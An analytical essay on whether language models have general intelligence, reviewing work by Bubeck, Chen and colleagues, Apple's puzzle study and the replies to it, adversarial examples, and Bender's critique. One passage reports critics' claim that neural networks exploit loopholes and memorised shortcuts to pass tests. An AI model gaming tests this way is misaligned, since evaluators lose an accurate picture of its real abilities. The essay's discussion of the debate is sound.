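In 2023 OpenAI reported that its model GPT-4 scored in about the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, which American lawyers must generally pass before they can practise. The exam covers only a small part of a lawyer's work. This narrowness is acceptable for people because candidates who pass have usually picked up many of the other skills too. Anyone who expects the same of a model is making the human-template assumption.

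The legal philosopher Brian Leiter gives a specific reason for doubt in the discussion under Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026). He says that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. The models learn from written opinions, and judges sometimes leave out some of their reasons, such as views about economic policy. An exam on the written law wouldn't reveal this gap. Another commenter replies that the gap shows ignorance, not a lack of intelligence. That may be right, but it is the same problem for a client who needs to know how a judge will rule.

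Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft relied less on any one test in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023). They gave an early version of GPT-4 problems in mathematics, coding, medicine, law and psychology, and invented many of them so that the model couldn't simply repeat memorised answers. For example, they had it prove in rhyme that there are infinitely many primes, and draw a unicorn by writing code. They concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early, incomplete version of AGI.

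Readers did not have to take the model's ability on trust in the domains that Bubeck and colleagues tested. But the researchers took their definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement by 52 researchers that describes it as "a very general mental capability", which brings in the unity assumption. Their results also fitted the human template badly. The model could prove theorems in verse, but it answered 88 instead of 92 when asked for 7 × 4 + 8 × 8.

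Later that year, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig went further in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, published in Noema. They claimed that language models had already achieved the key property, generality, and compared them to ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, completed in 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, and later computers improved on it without becoming more general.

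The comparison leaves out why engineers could be sure of ENIAC's generality. A computer with loops and conditional instructions can run any program, given enough memory and time, and mathematicians can prove this from its design. Someone who had only seen such a machine calculate the paths of artillery shells could therefore know that it could also sort a list of names. Nobody has a comparable proof about language models. Seeing one write a sonnet and a legal brief is some evidence of how well it will do a third task, but how much depends on what the three tasks have in common.

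### The argument in Nature

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that current language models have general intelligence. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do.

In an article for the University of California, Erika Johnson sets out their criterion, which has two parts. Breadth means abilities in many domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. Depth means strong performance within those domains. Chen and colleagues also list four things that general intelligence does not require:

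- **Perfection:** experts make mistakes in their own fields.
- **Universal mastery:** nobody can do every cognitive task.
- **Similarity to humans:** the human brain is only one way to build a mind.
- **Superintelligence:** general intelligence need not exceed what people can do.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three levels. The first is roughly what a machine needs to pass a Turing test, in which it tries to seem human in a text conversation, and includes basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is superhuman performance, including revolutionary scientific discoveries. They don't require machines to reach the third level because few people ever do, and they say the best models have already reached the other two.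 In March 2025, for instance, other researchers at the same university reported that judges in a Turing test took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time.

The argument can be put like this:

1. People have general intelligence, and we can tell from their behaviour without looking inside their heads.
2. Current models do as well, across as wide a range, as the people we credit with it.
3. The same behaviour should earn machines the same verdict.
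4. So current models have general intelligence.

Line 3 can depend on the human-template assumption. Chen and colleagues write, in a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that we credit people with general intelligence "on the basis of much weaker evidence". We do, and reasonably, because we already know a lot about how human abilities go together. After a ten-minute chat with a stranger on a train, you can be fairly sure that she could plan a holiday or notice that she was lost. The same conversation with a model justifies less confidence, so asking for more evidence isn't a double standard. The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes the broader objection that knowing a human produced some behaviour is itself evidence of intelligence.

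The three levels have a similar problem, because their order comes from what people find hard. A person who makes revolutionary discoveries can nearly always hold an adequate conversation and solve practical problems. By the end of 2026 AI had reached the third level in mathematics, yet none of the six models that Hong tried at Epoch met the standard for an employee. Whether those models failed the second level is debatable, but a machine that has reached the third level in one field may not have reached the second in every other field.

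In a comment on Daily Nous, Daniel Story pointed out an apparent inconsistency in how Chen and colleagues use the human standard. They define general intelligence by the tasks humans can do. But when critics object that some of those tasks need a body, Chen and colleagues call the objection an anthropocentric bias, and argue that people would consider a disembodied alien intelligent if it communicated by radio. Story answers that such an alien might well be intelligent, but would lack general intelligence as they define it, because it couldn't do human tasks such as controlling movement.

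The best reply is that a standard can take its tasks from people without requiring a machine to do them the way people do. A bank can specify everything a cashier must do and then install a machine that works differently. Chen and colleagues can add that motor control isn't a cognitive task, and that "almost all" leaves room for exceptions. This answers much of Story's objection, but somebody still has to decide which human abilities count as cognitive, and leaving out whatever current models do badly would guarantee the conclusion. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) makes a related complaint, that human-level intelligence is an assortment of abilities, and that AI has it in one sense but not in another.

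Another philosopher, Kenny Easwaran, questions line 1 in the same Daily Nous thread. Chen and colleagues assume that people have general intelligence, and think that Alan Turing, who proposed the Turing test in 1950, would have agreed. They mention the view that general intelligence doesn't exist, even in people, but set it aside as too far from most discussion of AI. Easwaran doubts their reading of Turing. Turing had an exact idea of universality in computation, where one machine can do whatever any other can if given a code describing the other. Easwaran sees no clear sign that Turing thought intelligence worked like this, and suspects that talk of "general intelligence" illegitimately mixes this idea with whatever sort of intelligence people have.

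Easwaran accepts that people are more general than thermostats. But he thinks that some animals and AI systems, as well as corporations and even Wikipedia, are so different from people that neither they nor people count as more general. They have "different ranges of generality". He also considers the most serious attempt to define a universal intelligence, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter in 2007. Their ideal system does better on average than any other, but only when a particular probability distribution determines how often each problem comes up. Easwaran says that without an objectively correct distribution, it is implausible that anything could be universally intelligent in their sense.

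Chen has a good reply, quoted by Johnson: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs [large language models] do too." If nobody has general intelligence, Easwaran's doubt doesn't count against models in particular. But the reply works only if "general" means something like "wide", so that two quite different ranges of ability can both qualify. In that sense, the argument doesn't depend on any of the three assumptions. It shows that models are good at a great many things, but not that they will be good at a task nobody has tried them on.

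### When breadth is observed

An enthusiast can accept all this and reply that we no longer need to infer breadth, because we can observe it. A company that wants to know whether a model can translate contracts, debug software and summarise medical records can test it on each. When the tests cover the tasks that matter, the enthusiast no longer needs the bridging premise. Even if the folk theory were entirely wrong, the model would still be as useful, or as dangerous, as the tests indicate.

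This is the enthusiast's strongest answer, and it supports some conclusions about untested tasks. Suppose someone lists every task in an office, draws 100 at random, and finds that a model does 90 of them well. The model can probably do between 84% and 96% of the whole list well, for the same reason that a small poll can predict an election. This reasoning requires a random sample but no theory of intelligence. But benchmarks are not random samples of human work, because their designers prefer tasks that fit in a text box and have easily graded answers. A high average may therefore be little evidence of how well a model does the tasks they left out.

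OpenAI's mathematics release of October 2026 is an unusually good example of observed breadth. The company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 open problems. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent. The average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the problems came from most broad areas of mathematics. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples, which a long search might find, and most of the others were general proofs.

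Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. Three withdrawals out of 722 make little difference to the case for breadth.

The single prompt rules out the explanation that people had built a separate tool for each field or coached the model through each proof. The model also used the same method on very different problems. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes one of his favourite tricks, replacing a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time. Sauer found the trick, and two papers based on it, in the model's solutions to two problems that he says "could not be farther apart". This counts against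 the idea that the model's skills in different fields are separate, though it doesn't establish that a single capacity is behind all of its mathematics.

The model's 372 successes are only about 9% of the problems tried, or about 6% if only full solutions count. That is still astonishing for famous open problems, but the rate could vary widely between fields. It might be 9% everywhere, or 30% in some fields and almost zero in others. Success rates by field would therefore measure the model's breadth better than a list of the fields in which it had some success.

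Fields such as geometry and algebra differ in subject, but their open problems have a lot in common. Each is stated precisely, everything needed to solve it is in the literature or can be worked out from it, and an expert or a computer can check the answer step by step. A commenter on Leiter Reports explains that developers train reasoning models by rewarding them for answers that can be verified, which suits this kind of problem. The 372 results are therefore fairly good evidence about similar work outside mathematics, such as writing a program that must meet an exact specification, but much weaker evidence about jobs in which the goal is vague, the facts are missing or success takes years to recognise.

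Epoch's test of AI research had some of these difficulties, since a model could improve its score by luck, whereas a proof checker rejects a flawed proof however often someone submits it. Epoch didn't test the model behind the 722 manuscripts, so we can't tell from this comparison how that model would have scored. But the comparison suggests where to look for the limits of a mathematician-like AI. An enthusiast who averages over many benchmarks could easily miss those limits.

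A model with broad mathematical ability could also matter in other fields, even if it had no other skills. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knows of no direct practical uses for the October results, but he has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could do new things with them, some of practical value. An enthusiast who expects AI to transform science through mathematics can make that case without assuming that the model could run a laboratory.

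## Do the skeptics' arguments depend on it?

Skeptics can err at the bridging premise, just as enthusiasts can. Some infer from a bizarre failure that a system has no intelligence. Others infer from how a system works that its successes aren't real competence. A few reject the concept of intelligence used throughout the debate, so they are the hardest to fit into the claim that both camps share a folk theory.

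### Images that fool machines but not people

In 2014 Christian Szegedy and colleagues described how to change a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, but an image classifier (a program that labels pictures) mislabels it. Researchers call such images adversarial examples. Chilson and Schwitzgebel recount how critics interpreted them. In 2015 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that classifiers do not learn the true concepts behind the labels, and compared the classifiers to a Potemkin village, which looks real only from the expected angle. In 2018 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus used adversarial examples to argue that deep learning is superficial.

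The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A slightly altered photo of a dog, which anyone would still call a dog, makes the classifier answer "cat".
2. Anything that could really recognise dogs would not make this mistake.
3. So the classifier's correct answers on ordinary photos are a sham.

Line 2 contains the human-template assumption. In people, the ability to recognise dogs in thousands of photos comes with the ability to ignore a little noise. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, showed that a machine can have the first ability without the second. They altered images until a classifier gave a chosen wrong label, and then treated that label as correct. A picture that looked like a dog to any person might therefore be labelled a cat. They trained a new classifier on only these pictures, and it did well on unaltered photos. So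 the alterations must have contained patterns that help to tell cats from dogs, even though people can't see them.

Later work limits this explanation without overturning it. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of the patterns are small parts of things people do see, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the patterns are as useful as ordinary visual features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial images exploit a blind spot in one trained network rather than any such pattern.

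None of this refutes Goodfellow's claim that classifiers had not learned the concepts people use, and Ilyas and colleagues' result supports it. But that claim doesn't imply that the classifiers' successes were fake. Some practical conclusions follow without any theory of intelligence. For example, an engineer who wants a car to read road signs that vandals have put stickers on can reject a classifier that stickers fool.

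### The Illusion of Thinking

A similar dispute over language models broke out in June 2025, when Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025). They tested reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, on four puzzles whose size could be varied. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

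Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi almost every time. From seven or eight disks on, the models' accuracy fell steeply, soon approaching zero. As they neared this collapse, they also wrote out less of their reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. Giving them the solution method didn't help. In River Crossing, a puzzle about ferrying actors and their agents over a river without leaving an actor with a rival agent, Claude went wrong after about four moves of an 11-move solution, though it could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models were trained on few examples of River Crossing because these are rare on the web. They concluded that current methods may be running into fundamental barriers to general reasoning. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published by Communications of the ACM, Marcus agreed that reasoning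 models still could not reason reliably about problems unlike their training data.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by Claude, attributes the models' failures to the design of the tests. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three, so Apple had marked models down for not solving unsolvable puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, models sometimes stopped listing moves and wrote that the pattern continued. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks, several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, nearly always wrote a correct one, though there were few trials.

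Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible puzzles from a revised version, but pointed out that models had already failed with three pairs. They also argued that answer length did not explain the failures, because with eight disks the first wrong move typically came at about move 40 of 255.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested both sides' claims on another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but struggled with five pairs and a boat for three, so size alone did not explain the difficulty. On the Tower of Hanoi, it began to fail at around eight disks even though it was asked for only a few moves at a time. Long answers were therefore at most part of the problem.

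*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) offers a better explanation, finding that the collapse fits an accumulation of small random errors and is not a failure of reasoning. A model that gets one move in 1,000 wrong will solve the five-disk puzzle 97% of the time but the ten-disk puzzle only 36% of the time. Apple's results don't fit a constant error rate, however, so errors must become more frequent as the puzzle grows. A first error at about move 40 suggests that 2 or 3% of moves are wrong, and at 2.5% a model would solve the five-disk puzzle less than half the time.

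Voting can also correct slips. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes just over a million moves, by splitting it into single steps and having repeated runs of a model vote on each. If each answer were wrong one time in 1,000, independently of the others, a majority of three would be wrong about three times in a million, which would still give only a 4% chance of a perfect run. A majority of five would be wrong about once in 100 million, raising the chance to 99%.

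Apple's narrower finding has held up for models that work alone. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, on nine puzzles and again found that performance collapsed sharply when the puzzles required too many steps. This conclusion does not depend on a folk theory, because the tests directly measure the ability it describes.

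The folk theory appears where Shojaee and colleagues explain why they didn't let the models use tools. They compare the models to a student who wants to use software in an integration exam, and ask how a model that can't reliably carry out steps on its own could be expected to write complex code. The worry is sensible for a student, since someone who keeps losing track of a procedure will probably program badly too. But the models Lawsen tested wrote correct programs for puzzles far larger than those they could solve by hand. In 2026 Claude went much further and helped produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in code that a computer could check.

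### Failing a test without lacking the ability

Lawsen's reply relies on a distinction between competence and performance that the linguist Noam Chomsky made in 1965. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, the philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard of success on a task, and competence as its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and a student who panics may perform badly despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers readily suspect language models of cheating but rarely ask whether something like panic made them fail.

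They call this neglect auxiliary oversight. For example, researchers can test whether a model is sensitive to grammar by asking it which is better, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied". But that also tests whether the model can answer questions about grammar. Researchers can instead compare the probabilities the model gives the two sentences. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found that models often score higher with this direct method.

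Another study compared people with models on verbs separated from their subjects by nested clauses, and people did better. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had not. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting.

Defenders of AI can abuse this kind of excuse. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, warn that anyone who blames a failure on outside factors needs independent evidence, because without it the excuse can be used to protect a theory from any result. Lampinen supplied such evidence by removing the supposed obstacle and showing that performance recovered. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found no recovery when they removed the need for long answers, which makes answer length a much weaker excuse.

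Whether an obstacle counts as outside the ability also depends on the claim. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell gave models letter puzzles such as "ABC is to ABE as MNO is to what?" and found that the models did worse when the alphabet was shuffled. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet requires counting, which models were bad at without tools. This is a good defence of the claim that models can draw analogies at all, but it doesn't help someone who needs a model to work with an unfamiliar ordering.

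Skeptics can also set the human standard too high. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner answers the common criticisms that neural networks need too much data, break easily, can't be understood and exploit loopholes instead of learning real solutions. He argues that each criticism involves a biased comparison with people. In an earlier draft, *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, he calls one such bias "anthropofabulation", which means scoring a machine or an animal against an inflated picture of human performance. He says critics examine the machine's score closely but seldom ask how the human equivalent was chosen and scored.

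Apple's study is open to this objection because it reports no human scores on its puzzles. Few people could write out all 1,023 moves for the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi without a mistake, and many would give up or write "and so on". If so, the premise that anything with real intelligence would succeed is false. The models still do badly at the puzzle, but their failure can't show that they lack intelligence.

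### Does it matter how a machine gets its answers?

A skeptic may grant that a model performs well but say it isn't really reasoning, because it doesn't work the way people do. Millière and Rathkopf call this mechanistic chauvinism when the skeptic assumes that any method unlike the human one must lack generality. This assumption closely resembles the human template, since it ties an ability to the way people happen to exercise it.

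Their example is addition. A model that had only memorised a huge table of sums would not be competent, because it couldn't add numbers outside the table, but one that had learned a general method would be, even if no person adds that way. Testing a model on new problems can often reveal which kind it is. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers, far too many for any model to store, so one that correctly adds pairs picked at random must be using something more general than a table.

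Chen and colleagues call it an anthropocentric bias to judge machines by stricter standards than people. In the Daily Nous discussion, Tim Maudlin replies that how an output was produced is ordinary evidence. He argues that a large enough look-up table could in principle hold a suitable reply to anything a person might type, yet nobody would call it intelligent. He also points out that a quick glance in a grocery store is enough to tell that a piece of fruit was grown, but wouldn't be if you knew that many people had been making convincing imitations.

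Maudlin is right about this, and the point also counts against careless enthusiasts. Millière and Buckner describe a test in which GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-olds on stories about people with false beliefs. Small changes that left the required reasoning intact made language models do much worse. The original test may show that a child understands other minds, but a model may pass it by drawing on similar stories in its training data. Mitchell, a leading skeptic, makes the same point in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, where she expressly rejects the human-template assumption. She argues that tests designed for people rest on assumptions that may be false of systems able to memorise answers or exploit shortcuts.

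But Maudlin claims more than the look-up table supports. When another commenter asks whether a machine's results could ever be good enough to show intelligence by themselves, Maudlin says no. He adds that language models prove that an unintelligent system can produce good answers without being larger than the visible universe, as a look-up table might have to be. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. The table shows that some ways of producing good answers don't count as intelligence. To put language models in the same category, a skeptic has to say what their method lacks.

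Maudlin's standard is that a system should do something appropriately similar to what people do. He doesn't require a human body, and would more readily credit a silicon-based alien that had evolved. But he also says we don't understand how people do it, which makes similarity hard to judge. His argument is a good reason to demand more evidence from a machine than from a person, but not to decide in advance that no evidence would be enough.

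Skeptics can also be wrong about how AI systems work. Elsewhere in the thread, a commenter contrasts human pattern recognition with the mechanical search of a chess computer. Buckner answers with the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat a top Go player. Its developers once switched off its search so that it couldn't look ahead, and it still played as well as skilled people by pattern recognition alone.

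### Rejecting the concept itself

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, rejects the picture that both camps supposedly share. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term "artificial intelligence" has never named a coherent set of technologies. People apply it to programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, match faces and generate text. Bender explicitly rejects the unity assumption, saying that using one name for all these programs creates the illusion of a single thing that can learn flexibly. The single-scale assumption is also incompatible with Bender's view that human intelligence is an ill-defined concept, rooted in race science and in the idea that one number can represent a person's abilities.

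Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, treat "artificial general intelligence" the same way. They note that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said he had no short definition of AGI, while a leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI defined it by whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit. They see the term as a vague promise that attracts money and helps technology companies avoid accountability. Hanna and Bender are therefore counterexamples to any claim that all prominent skeptics believe the folk theory.

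Bender even explains how the human-template assumption misleads people. To understand a sentence, we work out what its author was trying to convey, given what we think the author knows and believes. This requires us to imagine a mind behind the words, and we do so by reflex even when a machine produced them. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a chatbot with simple rules that could turn "You hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you?", but his secretary still asked him to leave the room while she was using it.

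Bender still judges chatbots by the standard of human understanding in one respect. She says that today's chatbots, like ELIZA, only manipulate the form of language, because no mind behind the text means anything by it. This is a reasonable standard for deciding whether a chatbot means what it writes. But it is little help in judging which tasks a model can do, because a proof that passes a computer's checks is correct whether or not its author meant anything by it.

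Hanna and Bender do draw conclusions about tasks. They object that talk of AGI leads people to think that a program good at one thing, predicting words from other words, could do science autonomously or fill gaps in social services. But predicting words is "one thing" only as a description of the model's initial training. Predicting the next line of a proof well takes different skills from predicting the next line of a recipe. Millière and Buckner use the term "Re-description Fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that a phrase like "next-token prediction" can settle what a model can do. A model's abilities depend on the mechanisms that training produced, which the phrase doesn't describe.

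This argument doesn't rely on the folk theory's three assumptions, so it is a different kind of mistake. Bender's remark that AI systems are all separate and purpose-built has a similar weakness. It is true of systems for face matching and protein folding, but misleading about a language model that can translate, write code and prove theorems.

### Which skeptical claims have held up?

Models have since overcome several predicted or reported failures. They have solved large River Crossing puzzles and a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, and matched people on nested clauses. Marcus thought Apple's results were bad news for anyone who hoped that reasoning would rescue language models, but by October 2026 an OpenAI model had fully solved more than 200 open problems in mathematics. Bender quotes an 1843 letter in which Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's planned computer, "has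 no power of anticipating any analytical relations or truths". That was a fair description of the Engine, but it is plainly no longer true of all machines.

The skeptics' complaints about reliability have held up better. A model that is right 999 times in 1,000 would score very well on most benchmarks but would almost certainly fail at a job with 10,000 steps if nothing caught its errors. Bender cites a survey of documented failures by Deborah Raji and colleagues, who found that AI systems fail because designers set them impossible tasks, engineers build them badly, they break down in ordinary use, and sellers overstate what they do. Anyone can check these problems system by system without taking a view on intelligence.

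Bender's objections to how companies and governments use AI depend even less on the folk theory. She argues that AI firms hide and underpay the people who label their data, which would be just as wrong if the resulting models were brilliant. She also objects to letting software make decisions that officials should answer for. In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that a chatbot called Diella would count as a cabinet minister and decide public tenders, to prevent corruption. Bender replies that awarding contracts probably takes judgment, and that elected officials are shirking their duty if they hand it to a machine. That objection would stand even if Diella chose better than any minister, because voters can't hold a chatbot to account. She also predicts that its choices would be at best a lottery and more probably biased, but this is a claim about what the system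 can do, and someone would have to test it on real tenders.

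## Does this picture unite the two camps or divide them?

In November 2025, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard argued in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* that researchers draw contrary conclusions from the same data because they hold contrary views of what intelligence is. This is nearly the opposite of what Chilson and Schwitzgebel argued three months later, that both camps make the same mistake. If Oldenburg and colleagues are right, most of the folk theory belongs to only one camp, and any mistakes the other camp makes must have a different source.

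### Realists and pluralists

Oldenburg and colleagues call the two views realism and pluralism. Realists hold that intelligence is the same single computational process in every system, that science can discover it, and that researchers can rank systems by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists deny all three claims. They think intelligence consists of many capacities with no common measure, that each capacity makes sense only in its own setting, and that comparing the intelligence of very different systems is therefore impossible or meaningless.

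Desert ants find their way home by keeping track of the distances and directions they have walked. This works well on featureless ground but would fail in a forest, where landmarks are more useful. A realist thinks ants and forest animals solve the same problem, planning a path, under different conditions. A pluralist replies that only an outside observer sees these as a single problem.

Realism roughly combines the unity and single-scale assumptions. It doesn't include the human-template assumption, since a realist can believe that an octopus and a person approximate the same process yet have quite different strengths.

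Researchers seldom state either view, so Oldenburg and colleagues offer a table of signs by which to recognise them. These are five of its eight rows, in simpler words:

| Topic | Realist | Mixed | Pluralist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing systems | "X is more intelligent than Y" | "X is more intelligent at this task" | Such comparisons are a category mistake |
| Benchmarks | One score across many domains | Scores by domain, plus an overall ranking | Separate scores, never combined |
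| Scaling laws | AI is converging on AGI | Real progress, with gaps | Models are getting better at particular benchmarks |
| Failures | Engineering problems that more scale or data may fix | Some of each | Fundamental mismatches |
| Main risks | AGI | Both | Near-term harms in particular settings |

Their main example contrasts *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, by Bubeck and colleagues, with Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. Bubeck and colleagues took GPT-4's success in many domains as a sign of one general ability, and its weakness at planning as a missing component that engineers could add. Mitchell argued that success at narrow tasks is not necessarily a step towards general intelligence.

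The two papers make opposite assumptions, but they interpret different data. Mitchell's paper came out in 2021, two years before GPT-4, and the supposed first steps it discusses include the chess computer Deep Blue and GPT-2, a much weaker model than GPT-4.

The dispute over emergent abilities is a better example. Some researchers saw larger models suddenly acquire skills such as arithmetic and took this as a leap in reasoning. Others replied that the leap came from how the tests were scored. Suppose four successively larger models improve steadily, getting each digit of a ten-digit answer right 50%, 65%, 80% and 95% of the time. If only completely correct answers count and errors are independent, the models score 0.1%, 1%, 11% and 60%, which looks like a sudden breakthrough.

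Here two groups read the same results differently. But anyone can settle this part of the dispute by scoring the answers digit by digit, and a realist can accept the result as easily as a pluralist. Oldenburg and colleagues would answer that a deeper question remains, whether a model that produces correct sums is doing arithmetic in the sense that people do. That question is philosophical, and its answer doesn't affect which sums the next model will get right.

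The table is also circular. People count as realists or pluralists partly because of how they interpret scaling laws and failures, so those labels can't also explain the interpretations. A fair test needs separate evidence of what people think intelligence is.

### Where eight prominent people stand

Many of the best-known figures in the debate have said publicly whether they think intelligence is one capacity and whether they treat the human mix of abilities as the standard.

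Oldenburg and colleagues consider Bostrom a realist, and *Superintelligence* does place people and machines on a single scale. But Bostrom doesn't expect machines to have the same combination of abilities as people, as the book's warning about an AI with an IQ of 6,455 shows.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answers yes to both questions. He wrote on X in December 2025 that human brains are extremely general and could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He usually defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities people have, reasoning that the human brain is the only proof we have that general intelligence is possible.

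Hassabis was replying to Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who had said in an interview that general intelligence doesn't exist because people are highly specialised. Even so, LeCun uses people as a standard for learning. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he contrasts machines with teenagers, who can learn to drive in about 20 hours.

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles for testing AI, is harder to classify. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills, which sounds like one capacity, and Oldenburg and colleagues use it to illustrate realism. But Chollet also argues in it that human intelligence is general only across the range of tasks people face, and that tests for machines should stay within that range. He is therefore much more committed to the human standard than to a universal capacity.

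Marcus treats human intelligence as a minimum for AGI, not a template. In a 2022 open letter to Elon Musk, he defined AGI as any intelligence that is flexible and general, and at least about as resourceful and reliable as human intelligence. He added that there might be many such intelligences. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, he says he wants AGI to combine human strengths with those of machines, and has no interest in one that can't do arithmetic.

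Chen and colleagues draw their tasks from what people do, but their argument doesn't require intelligence to be a single capacity. Mitchell has since rejected the human template she relied on in 2021. Bender rejects the whole concept of intelligence, though she still judges chatbots by the standard of human understanding.

| | One capacity? | Human profile the standard? | Verdict on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
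| Bostrom | Mostly yes | No | Machines will probably surpass people |
| Hassabis | Yes | Yes | AGI is fairly near, but current models lack some abilities |
| Chen and colleagues | Not needed | For the tasks only | Current models have general intelligence |
| Chollet | Yes, within the human range | Yes | AGI is coming, but not from scaling alone |
| LeCun | No | For speed of learning | Language models are a dead end, but machines will surpass people |
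| Mitchell | No | Leaned yes in 2021, later no | Skeptical |
| Marcus | Probably not | As a minimum | Language models alone won't lead to AGI |
| Bender | Rejects the concept | For understanding language | AI is oversold |

Some of these placements are debatable, and eight famous people aren't a representative sample. The first column gives some support to Oldenburg and colleagues, since the clearest yes comes from an enthusiast and the clearest refusals come from skeptics of language models. But these people's verdicts don't follow from their answers.

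LeCun and Hassabis disagree about whether general intelligence exists, but both expect machines to overtake people. Hassabis and Chollet both think there is something general to build and that current models don't have it. Chen and colleagues say current models already have general intelligence, and their argument doesn't require it to be a single capacity. Mitchell changed her mind about the human template but remained a skeptic.

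A verdict on AI depends on facts about what models can do and how fast they are improving, as well as on a theory of intelligence. Realists think there is a scale of intelligence, but that doesn't tell them how far up it any model has got. Pluralists think there is no such scale, but they can still believe that machines will be able to do every job in the economy within ten years.

Pluralism even makes one common kind of dismissal harder to defend. Oldenburg and colleagues attribute to pluralists the view that language models merely match statistical patterns and lack core aspects of human reasoning. But if minds have no common measure, a language model that lacks human reasoning is no more defective than a person who lacks an ant's sense of direction. Anyone who calls this lack a sign of low intelligence is again using the human mind as the standard. A pluralist can consistently claim only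 that the model will fail at particular tasks that need such reasoning, and must then show which tasks those are.

### Disagreement without a theory of intelligence

People can also disagree about AI for reasons unrelated to what intelligence is, such as money. Hamel and Zanini (2026) write in *Closing the AI Hype Gap* that forecasts from Silicon Valley boardrooms, such as AGI by 2027, supplied the rationale for a boom in capital spending. Companies that need investors have a reason to publicise their most exciting forecasts, and critics can profit from books and consulting that warn against hype. These interests help explain which forecasts get repeated, but a forecast may still be right even if the forecaster profits from it.

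Differences in extrapolation probably explain more of the disagreement. Suppose two people agree that today's models can finish software tasks that take a skilled person one day. One expects this length to double every six months and the other every year. For four years from now, the first predicts that models will handle tasks of 256 days, about a working year, and the second predicts 16 days, about three working weeks. Their forecasts could differ this much even if they held the same theory of intelligence, or had no theory at all.

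Anthropic's surveys of August 2026 found a gap of this sort. The researchers asked 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level discovery, as well as a skilled professional. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the company's responding staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Yet the two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, according to Park's (2026) Korean-language summary of the research, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*.

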